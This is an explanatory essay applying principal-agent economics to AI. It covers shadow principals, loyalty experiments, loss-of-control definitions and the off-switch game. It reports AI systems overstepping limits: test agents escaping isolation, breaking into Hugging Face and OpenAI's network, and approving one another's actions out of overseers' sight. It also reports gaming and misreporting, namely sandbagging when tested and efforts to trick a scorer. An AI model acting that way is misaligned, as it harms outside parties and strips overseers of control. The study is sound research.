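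Designers could try to bring wages back by building a system that wants something they control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to receive secret strings of numbers. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the first string would give the AI 99% of the satisfaction it could ever get, and the next 99% of what was left. It would then care mostly about the next string and have little reason to risk it for a long-term plan. Bostrom worries that the AI might distrust the people who hold the strings and take dangerous precautions, and that those people might not be able to tell whether its work was good for them.

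Existing language models can at least play the role of a paid worker. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. But effort and pay in such a game are just numbers in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence that payment would motivate a model outside the game.

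### Whose agent is it?

Bostrom distinguishes two agency problems in the development of a highly capable AI. The project's sponsors, perhaps a government or wealthy investors, must get the engineers to build what they asked for. The engineers must then get the AI to do what they intended. Bostrom regards the sponsors' problem as ordinary, because both sides are human, and the engineers' problem, which he calls the control problem, as new. Solving one doesn't solve the other, since an AI could do exactly what its engineers intended even if they had ignored their sponsors.

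Commercial systems add more parties. One company may train a model, another may build a shopping assistant on top of it, and a customer may then ask the assistant to find her a car. The assistant is supposed to serve the customer, but the two companies have largely determined how it behaves before she uses it.

Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve while its user believes that she alone controls it. Stocker and Lehr expect that companies may redirect some advertising money from websites to AI development, because an agent that shops for people doesn't look at advertisements. They also expect people with more skill and money to be better protected, since these people can build or customise their own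 systems.

For the user, a shadow principal's influence is like a hidden bias. The mayor knew her engineer's bias, so she could set a ceiling that accounted for it. A traveller who doesn't know that her assistant favours one airline has no reason to restrict the assistant.

Some competing loyalties are desirable, though. The economist Anton Korinek distinguishes direct alignment, whether a system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also includes its effects on other people. An assistant that helped its user defraud a neighbour would have good direct alignment but poor social alignment. When several parties are involved, asking who set each of the terms, and for whose benefit, is often more useful than looking for a single principal.

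### Tests of divided loyalty

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports an early experiment on this kind of conflict. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a shopping assistant that served a customer's best interests but also represented a company. In one version, the company was OpenAI, and the customer wanted to rent a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. In the other, the company was Shell, and the assistant had to choose between a $40,000 Tesla and a $50,000 Porsche Cayenne for a customer who preferred an electric car but was open to alternatives.

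The assistant also had to explain its choice. Phelps and Ranson varied who would supposedly read the explanation: the company, the customer, both or neither. They ran 960 trials, 30 for each combination of two versions, four audiences, two models and two settings for the randomness of the output.

The assistant chose the romantic comedy every time. In the Shell version, the two models behaved differently. These counts combine both randomness settings and leave out runs with no recorded choice:

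| Who would read the explanation | GPT-3.5 chose the Porsche | GPT-4 chose the Porsche |
|---|---|---|
| Shell and the customer | 41 of 58 | 60 of 60 |
| Shell only | 39 of 59 | 60 of 60 |
| Customer only | 0 of 51 | 60 of 60 |
| Neither | 2 of 41 | 53 of 60 |

GPT-3.5 favoured the customer almost every time Shell would not see its explanation. Phelps and Ranson take this as a sign that transparency rules could help to align such systems. However, the customer benefited from hiding the explanation from Shell, and letting her see it made little difference if Shell could see it too.

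The experiment shows that a model can override a user it has been told to serve, but it is weaker evidence about interests that a model has acquired in training. The prompt told the assistant that it was "deeply committed to Shell Oil" and wanted to maximise the company's profits, so GPT-4 may simply have followed the longer and more emphatic of two conflicting instructions. Phelps and Ranson meant the text about Shell to stand in for training. They argue that training can't remove such conflicts, because a developer aligns a model with one group of people and then releases it to millions of others who disagree with that group and with each other. In the romantic comedy example, the assistant failed its customer but did what OpenAI, and probably most people, would have wanted.

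In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models and no rival company. They gave 13 models access to the profiles and emails of 32 invented users and asked for recommendations on flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight models systematically suggested more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request. For flights from Denver to Chicago, the average price gap was $198 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $92 with GPT-5.5.

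If a user says only that she has a meeting in Chicago, it may be sensible for an AI system to recommend a more expensive flight if she is wealthy, since richer people may well want a better seat. This is much harder to defend when she asks for the cheapest flight. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The difference was only about $20 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

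A fixed price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that the models may interpret "cheapest" based on what they think the user can afford. A specific number is less open to interpretation, much as the mayor's ceiling limited the engineer whatever he thought the bridge needed.

Nobody in this test paid or told the models to favour expensive flights, so the steering may come from training alone, without a shadow principal. Priyanshu and colleagues do not claim that the models have intentions, and they measured only how recommendations changed with the user's apparent wealth. Their users were artificial and each made a single request, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be for real customers, who can reply by asking for something cheaper.

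*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests for other failures of loyalty in agents that deal with another party on a principal's behalf. An agent might keep the principal's secrets but still give in on price, or concede in a document what it had withheld in conversation. An agent that refused every request would avoid these failures, so the test includes a harmless task that an agent can fail only by refusing. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reviews similar work, including a study of cases where succeeding in a negotiation is not the same as serving the user.

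### Paying for the right model

Wages and costly effort matter again when the agent is a business that uses AI to do a job for someone else. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent who chooses which language model to use and how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) to pay for. The principal sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share of its value.

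In the model, quality rises with the number of tokens, *x*, but levels off:

quality = *M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)).

Here *M* is the best accuracy the language model can reach and *k* is how fast it gets there. If the agent's share is *α* and each token costs *c*, the agent gains *α* × quality − *cx*. It stops adding tokens when the next one would cost more than it brings in. A larger share therefore buys more tokens, and at some point it may also make the agent switch to a better language model. (A fuller version adds the tokens that a model uses before it gets anything right.)

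Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model levelled off at 50% accuracy and a larger one at 82%. They assumed that the larger one cost four times as much per token. Their formulas then give the following results, with each percentage point of accuracy worth 1:

| Agent's share | Language model chosen | Accuracy | Value the principal keeps |
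|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Smaller | 43% | 37 |
| 0.30 | Smaller | 47% | 33 |
| 0.37 | Larger | 71% | 44 |

Raising the share from 0.14 to 0.30 wastes the principal's money, because the agent only works the small model a little harder. At about 0.37 the agent switches, and the principal is better off despite paying more. When Sreenivas and Larson had a simple learning program play the agent, it switched at about 0.41. They chose most of the costs so that a switch would occur, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a guide to market prices.

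The contract creates incentives for whoever receives the share and pays for the tokens. In this paper, that party is a specialist using publicly available models, such as a company that sells automated legal research. The specialist is tempted to use a cheap model and keep the difference, which is ordinary moral hazard. The same would apply if the customer were an AI system delegating work, as long as someone on the other side stood to gain or lose money. Phelps, in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies*, likewise notes that rewards and penalties for AI agents today mostly go to their operators or designers.

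The Llama model gets nothing, whatever share the principal offers. A better contract can fix poor answers if the cause is that the company chose the model to save money. But if the cause is something the model learned in training, the contract can only give the company a reason to retrain or replace it, assuming the company notices the fault and can still act.

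## Authority that can and cannot be taken back

A company that retrains or replaces a faulty model takes back authority it had delegated. Most principals can do this with most agents. The mayor can overrule her engineer, and the business owner can fire her salesperson. With advanced AI, the worry is that a principal might one day be unable to take authority back. People call this losing control, but they also use the phrase for much milder things.

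### Three meanings of "loss of control"

Two of the meanings of "loss of control" are familiar from models of delegation: the principal gives up a choice, or she ends up with a worse outcome. When Aghion and Tirole write that more real authority for an agent "results in a loss of control for the principal", they mean that the agent now makes choices the principal would have made differently.

In its most serious sense, loss of control means that the principal can no longer correct, stop or replace the agent. She could lose that power while the agent is still doing what she wants, and find out only when she changes her mind.

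Writers on AI catastrophe have this last meaning in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of experts, defines loss-of-control scenarios as those in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes scenarios in which people could regain control at great cost. The previous edition (2025) referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control". *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording left it unclear whether such scenarios counted.

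The new definition still combines cases where regaining control is extremely costly, and the principal must decide whether it is worth doing, with cases where it is impossible and she has no decision to make. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its entire classification of incidents on this distinction.

Stix and colleagues contrast the Safety Report with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is concerned with humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that cheats on a test arguably meets that description already, because its user can't reliably direct it. So does a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its user told it to change nothing. Neither case comes close to meeting the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was easy.

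Instead of choosing between the definitions, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Relatively easy |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | As severe as possible, such as human extinction | Impossible |

They rank scenarios by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.

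They found persistence hard to estimate separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both scales. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal, and their graph can't show a disaster that ends quickly or a mild condition that nobody can reverse, though both are possible. A blackout might cost billions and be over in a day, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that scenarios from which nobody can regain control will vary in severity. Persistence matters in its own right because a principal who can no longer stop or replace an agent that is doing little harm has no protection if it later does more.

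The Safety Report deals mainly with "active" scenarios, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, rather than "passive" ones, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer exercise control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both. In either scenario, the principal may be unable to take the decision back.

### Lending a decision

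In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal can give formal authority away. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume instead that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. No contract can prevent this, so formal authority stays at the top and subordinates make decisions only as long as the boss lets them.

Lending authority to a subordinate is useful only if he trusts his boss not to take it back whenever she dislikes one of his decisions. A court won't enforce her promise to let him keep it, so the promise has to be part of what economists call a relational contract, which each side keeps because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it.

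Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager lets a buyer choose the firm's suppliers. If the buyer trusts her to accept his choices, he searches hard and earns her an average of 10 a month, including his occasional bad choices. If he expects her to overrule him, he searches less hard and earns her 6. One month he picks a supplier who will cost her 20. Overruling him would save her the 20 but lose her 4 in every later month they work together.

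If there is a 90% chance each month that they will still be working together the next, she can expect nine more months. Overruling him would cost her 36, so she accepts the bad supplier. If the chance is 80%, she can expect only four more months and would lose 16, so she overrules him. The buyer can work this out too, so at 80% he won't trust her promise.

The boss's temptation to overrule depends on what she knows. If she finds out about the bad supplier only after the order has gone through, it is too late to overrule the choice. Baker and colleagues show that a boss's information affects an organisation's decisions partly by changing how tempted she is to break her word.

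The boss in this theory can take decisions back so easily that she struggles to convince her subordinate she won't. With AI, the usual concern is that taking a decision back may be too hard. If an AI system works just as well when people overrule it, its principal doesn't need to promise not to overrule it and gives up nothing by keeping every right to intervene, but she also has to be able to use those rights.

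### Noticing, stopping and replacing

To take a decision back, the principal has to notice that something is wrong. This is difficult if she delegated the decision because she knew less than the agent. It can be difficult even when the mistake is visible. The Safety Report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

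Testing the system beforehand may not be enough either. According to the Safety Report, leading models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.

The principal must also be able to stop the agent, which for a program means cutting off its access or shutting down the computers it runs on. A system that could copy itself to other computers would be much harder to stop. In one laboratory study, a model copied files that researchers had described as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server. But in February 2026 the Safety Report judged that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing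 power.

Finally, the principal has to be able to do without the agent or find another. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) argues that this becomes harder the longer a government relies on AI. The standard model assumes that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A government that has let its expert staff go, spent heavily on a system and tied itself to one supplier can no longer make such an offer.

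Suppose an AI system costs a tax office $3 million a year less than the assessors it replaced, but its mistakes turn out to cost $5 million a year. Keeping the system loses the office $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years. If the assessors still work there, the office should go back to them. If they have left and rebuilding the team would cost $12 million, keeping the system is the better choice over those five years. The supplier could raise its price by a total of almost $2 million over that period without losing the contract. The office still has the right to cancel, but it gains little from it, like the owner of the coal mine whose manager nobody could replace.

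Skills can fade even when the staff stay. The Safety Report cites a study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they started using it.

Wuttke and colleagues call the wider danger "failure by success", since early savings encourage a government to rely on AI more and hide how hard it would be to stop. In a British survey experiment, they had people read descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When a description stressed the efficiency of AI, people trusted government more but felt they had less control. When it stressed that officials could not easily understand, reverse or challenge what the system did, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The survey measured how people feel about such systems, so it doesn't show how often governments become locked in.

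### The off-switch game

An AI system might also interfere with the means of stopping it, even without a survival instinct. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep its off switch out of reach. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would give a robot a reason to leave the switch alone.

In the off-switch game, a robot has three options for a possible action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

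Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which. The expected values are

acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switching off: 0

deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human always makes the right choice for herself, deferring to her is never worse for a robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or hurt her, because she will stop it in exactly the cases where it would hurt her.

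The robot has to treat her decision as information about what she wants. If it believed she pressed the switch at random half the time, it would value deferring at −1 and switch itself off instead.

The robot also has to be unsure of the action's value to have a reason to defer. Suppose it is certain that the action is worth +10, and the human wrongly switches it off one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts. Sometimes that is the right design, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if the robot is certain and wrong, it bypasses the human who could have corrected it.

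The next table extends the example to other levels of confidence. The human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | −0.9 | Switches itself off |
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 | Defers |
| 90% | 7 | 7.9 | Defers |
| 97% | 9.1 | 8.7 | Acts |
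| 100% | 10 | 9 | Acts |

The robot stops deferring at a confidence of about 95%. If the loss from a bad action were 1,000 instead of 20, it would keep deferring until it was about 99.9% sure. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with a fallible human, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. A little uncertainty may not be enough to make it defer, as the 97% row shows.

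The models so far assume that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

For example, suppose a self-driving truck can tell whether its cargo is fragile, and a dispatcher can tell whether the road is rough. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. The trip is worth −20 if the cargo is fragile and the road is rough, +10 otherwise, and 0 if the dispatcher stops it. If the truck always asks before leaving, the dispatcher stops it on every rough road, because without knowing the cargo she expects the trip to be worth −5. The average value is then 5. If the truck asks only when the cargo is fragile, the average rises to 7.5, because cargo that isn't fragile now also travels on rough roads.

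The truck could also get 7.5 by asking every time and telling her what it was carrying. Better communication never lowers the expected payoff in the model. But a robot that can send only a limited message may defer less often than one that can't communicate at all.

The truck bypasses the dispatcher for her own good, but she can't tell it apart from a truck that leaves without asking because it has some other goal. The argument for deferring fails for a truck with another goal. Suppose the robot in the original example gained 10 from the action whatever the action was worth to the human. It would get 10 by acting and expect only 6 by deferring, because the human would stop it 40% of the time.

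Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask for human input might help reveal its goals, since human intervention hinders a badly aligned system more than a well-aligned one. They add that counting requests would not be enough, because a system could ask only when it expected people to agree with it and otherwise act without asking.

They also interpret the game as a problem of information. A switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it, and the robot may be the only one who could tell her when.

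### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of how this happened and how long it took to notice.

OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack test software to measure how dangerous its models might be. It deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its products, as it explained in its first statement on the incident (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal server. They were supposed to stay in isolated virtual computers and, in most tests, to work without contacting one another.

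Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. But the agents rarely gave up. They turned the internal server into a message board, used it to share ways of reaching the internet, and looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed on the board during the incident, 93% were among those 198.

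| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| Late May | Reached the internet | One team saw some of this activity |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the internal server | |
| 4–8 July | Caused the server to fail, then regained internet access and rebuilt the message board | Opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
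| 10–13 July | Found login details for Hugging Face and broke into its systems | |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | Traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents and announced this publicly |

OpenAI had the right to stop the agents at any time, but the alert that led it to do so came 68 days after the first message. The people who handled the server failure in July had not been told what one team saw in late May, at least not in a form that made its importance clear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

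Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

OpenAI first tried to regain control by taking away what the agents had gained, but it could still run the same kind of test again. By 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding the server, agents had found another way out. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. It later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it.

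In their written reasoning, the agents sometimes questioned whether they were allowed to do this. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised but might lead to a solution. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover a real company. A different agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. In the off-switch game, approval comes from the robot's principal. These agents sometimes waited for approval from one another, with no involvement from OpenAI's staff.

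The outside evidence covers only some of this. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt is from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing from their report that was important to their conclusions. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved and describes efforts lasting several days to trick the program that scored the test.

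But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This leaves out the weeks when OpenAI missed the warning signs and most of the week when the agents attacked OpenAI's own network. For those periods, the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account.

The incident counts as a loss of control under the European code, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. It does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of the alert, at a cost it could bear. However, it weakens the report's February judgment that AI agents could not yet operate by themselves for as long as a serious loss of control would require, because they lost track of longer tasks and adapted poorly to obstacles. Five months later, agents kept up an attack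 for days and found a new way out after OpenAI closed the old one.

The models did this with safeguards turned off, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they tried to keep the company from shutting them down. Stopping the tests was enough because the models apparently still ran on OpenAI's computers, even when code they had written was running elsewhere.

It also helped that OpenAI could do without the main model involved. It was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so deactivating it took nothing away from customers. OpenAI did delay training runs for its most advanced models and accepted slower research while it tightened security. It would have had more to lose by shutting down a model that millions of people used every day, and more reason to wait until it was sure something was wrong.

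## Whether more capable agents cost their principals more

Principals usually want the most capable agent they can afford. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson began a dispute about whether this is still wise when agents become much more capable than the people they work for. Much of the dispute is about how far economists' findings on human agents apply to AI.

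### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a slow loss of control that may end in a sudden one. The slow part comes from measurement. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can see which messages work, but it can't learn that way how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her. Christiano expects AI to become far better at whatever people can easily measure. Police forces might then cut reported crime by suppressing complaints, much as the teacher raised test scores by drilling. People would notice and improve the measures for a while, until the whole system became too complicated for them to correct.

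The sudden part comes from systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and being useful is a good way to gain influence, so a system that wanted influence would score well. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, which makes them more likely. But training changes a system gradually, so it may learn the intended goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to work. If influence-seeking systems did become common, they would behave well until a war or cyberattack left people unable to recover from many of them failing at once. People could also lose control quietly. Military leaders who still had formal authority but no real authority could issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

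Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, reads Christiano as expecting agents' rents and failures to grow so much faster than the work they do that people end up worse off than before. He replies that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. He finds it plausible that agency problems grow in proportion to the work. If people get twice as much from their agents, the agents also earn about twice as much rent, and about twice as much value is wasted.

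Hanson lists many things that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate, but greater intelligence is not among them. Models of agency typically assume a perfectly rational agent, which he describes as "infinitely smart", yet the rents in these models are still modest.

But a perfectly rational agent in these models is one that always picks the best option the model allows. It needn't have more options than anyone else, and its principal is usually perfectly rational too. For example, the business owner and her salesperson can both work out that a bonus of 25 is just enough. We can therefore learn little from these models about what happens when one side is much more capable than the other.

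Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to help run the kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with smarter advisers, and suspects the child would do better.

This seems right as a claim about averages. Suppose a mediocre regent is certain to leave the child with 50, while a brilliant one has a 90% chance of leaving her with 100 and a 10% chance of taking the throne and leaving her with nothing. The brilliant regent leaves her with 90 on average, but she might still choose the mediocre one if she could never get the throne back. History has examples of both kinds of regent, and some kings were killed by their own protectors.

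Hanson also argues that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded the same year, he adds that money spent on the problem early is not available later, when people will understand it better. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2019 because the Hugging Face incident has revealed some of those details.

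### How modest rents could shift power

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he expected enormous rents, and he said he didn't. He thought ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems rich as a group, giving humans a competitor. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

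Human owners can grow richer while their share of total savings falls. Suppose they start with savings of 100 and AI systems start with nothing. Each year the owners gain 60 from the systems' work and the systems keep 10, as in the sales example. The owners spend 55 and save 5, while the systems save everything. After 20 years each group has 200. The owners have doubled their savings but hold only half of the total, and their share is still falling.

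The rent in this example never rises above a seventh of the yearly gain. The important factors are how much each side saves and what it does with its savings, and agency models cover neither. Carlier and Davidson write that if an agent spends its earnings on a gun and shoots the principal, the result is very bad for her but isn't an agency rent.

They concede that Hanson's reading was reasonable, because Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while", which suggests that things then get worse. They are also unsure why people should care about their share of influence as well as the total. Their best guess is that influence is a contest over limited resources, so a smaller share eventually means less influence overall. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher they cite, doubts the slow part of the scenario because societies have increasingly relied on measurable targets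 since the industrial revolution, and life has mostly improved.

Christiano's answer also requires AI systems to keep what they earn. Today's systems are not paid. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages, so that a system's rent would be any extra computing power it could use for its own purposes. But a system that is switched off after each job can't save, and Hanson points out that most of what enslaved people earned above subsistence went to their owners. If the same is true of AI, the rents will go to the companies that own the systems.

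Nobody has a good estimate of how large the rents would be. Carlier and Davidson expect them to rise if AI takes on tasks that are harder to monitor, and to fall if many copies of a system compete for the same work. Copying may reduce rents less than it seems to, because copies with nothing to lose, like salespeople without savings, can't bid the rent away. The copies may also find it easy to coordinate, which Hanson himself lists among the things that make agency harder.

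Delegation could also cause such a shift without rents. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating to something like 100 billion AI workers. Reversing that decision would be difficult because people would have no alternative to the AI workforce and it could stop them. This would be an irrecoverable loss of control, and it would depend on how much work people had handed over, regardless of what the workers earned.

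### An action the principal never considered

Carlier and Davidson also discuss an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the disaster happens during the task. A single system quickly becomes far more capable than anything else. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in a way they never imagined.

The sales example can also cover both Hanson's proportional growth and this kind of accident. Suppose a better salesperson wins a bigger client, and his effort, his pay and the owner's gain all grow in proportion. The best salesperson can win a client worth 800. He may also notice that he can save himself a little work, worth 5 to him, by promising in the company's name to cover any loss the client ever suffers. The promise costs the owner 10,000 on average. Her contract doesn't forbid it because she never thought of it.

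| Client's value and what happens | Salesperson's gain | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 60 |
| 200 | 20 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 240 |
| 800, nobody thinks of the promise | 80 | 480 |
| 800, only the salesperson thinks of it | 85 | −9,520 |
| 800, the owner thinks of it too and forbids it | 80 | 480 |

Hanson's conclusion follows from the assumption that everything grows in proportion, which holds in every row but one. The disaster depends on other assumptions: the harmful action must exist, the agent must gain from it, and the owner must have overlooked it and be unable to undo it. A promise she could cancel the next day would cost her little. If she had thought of the promise but had no way to forbid it, she would have hired the salesperson with the client worth 400 and kept 240.

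Greater capability can harm the owner here only by making the agent more likely to find the action. It might also make him better at recognising that the promise would ruin the company, and if he cared about the owner at all, he would give up 5 to save her 10,000.

The salesperson's rent rises only from 80 to 85. Carlier and Davidson write that such an accident implies very high agency rents, but they use "rents" to mean the whole cost to the principal. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, nearly all of that cost is residual loss. Economists could therefore measure rents accurately, find them modest, and miss the danger. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) uses a wider measure, "agency loss", for the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. This measure would include the owner's loss of 10,000.

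A principal may also know that something could go wrong without knowing what. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the best salesperson will find some action that costs her 10,000, she expects to lose 100 that way and keep 380, which is still better than 240. She should choose the less able salesperson only if the chance is above 2.4%. But if her company would go bankrupt after losing 1,000, leaving others to bear the rest, she would accept a risk of up to 24%. Carlier and Davidson expect something similar under intense competition, such as a war, where delegating could benefit the principal but leave humanity as a whole worse off. They regard this as a problem of harm to third parties, which agency theory isn't designed to study.

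### Models with unaware principals

Standard models leave out the row in which the owner loses 9,520. They assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she can't see which one he takes. She can therefore predict how he will respond to any contract, so she won't offer one that leaves her worse off than not hiring him. As Carlier and Davidson say of the accident scenario, the models "assume, rather than show" that the danger doesn't exist.

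A few economists have built models in which the principal has in mind only some of the actions the agent can take. She offers the contract that would be best if those were the only actions, and the agent then chooses from all the actions available to him. In one such model, an employer hires a worker without realising that he can make his short-term results look better in ways that reduce her later profits. He does so, and she is worse off.

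Carlier and Davidson expect little from this approach, partly because the result follows so directly from the set-up. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide. Garrett replied that if the principal thinks only of carbon capture and overlooks a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, she "could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". He suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He added that nobody should read the literature as showing that such cases can't happen.

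A second difficulty is that the models assume answers to the questions people most want answered. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has said that designers can easily prevent harmful actions with simple terms in the objective. An agency model could show what would follow if he had overlooked a harmful action, but not whether he had overlooked one. Anyone building the model would also have to guess what a system far more intelligent than people might be able to do.

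Hanson disagreed in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post, arguing that real employers and clients are often unaware of what their agents can do. He added that if models without unawareness failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have plenty of reason to build models that include it. He concluded that either unawareness of AI differs greatly in kind or scale from the ordinary sort, or someone should be able to make a useful contribution by modelling it. Another reply in the thread pointed out that the theory of supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow quite directly.

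Unawareness can have less obvious consequences than in Garrett's example, because the agent can decide what to tell the principal. Suppose a mayor knows of two ways to repair a bridge. A patch fixes minor damage and is then worth 10 to her. A rebuild fixes major damage and is then worth only 4, because it is expensive. The two kinds of damage are equally likely, and the engineer knows which kind the bridge has. He gets 8 from using the right method, and neither of them gets anything from the wrong one. She lets him choose and gets 7 on average.

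The engineer has also heard of a cheaper way to fix major damage, worth 8 to the mayor but only 2 to him. If he told her, she would forbid rebuilding. Her average would rise to 9, but his would fall from 8 to 5, so he says nothing. The mayor can't rely on him to fill the gaps in her list, because he has the most reason to keep quiet about the options she would use to restrict him. She would do better to ask an engineer who won't be doing the work.

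This supports Hanson's view that such models can be useful, since it gives the principal some idea of whom to ask. But she can't learn from it how many options she is missing or how bad the worst of them is, and the accident scenario depends on both.

### Principals who are less able than their agents

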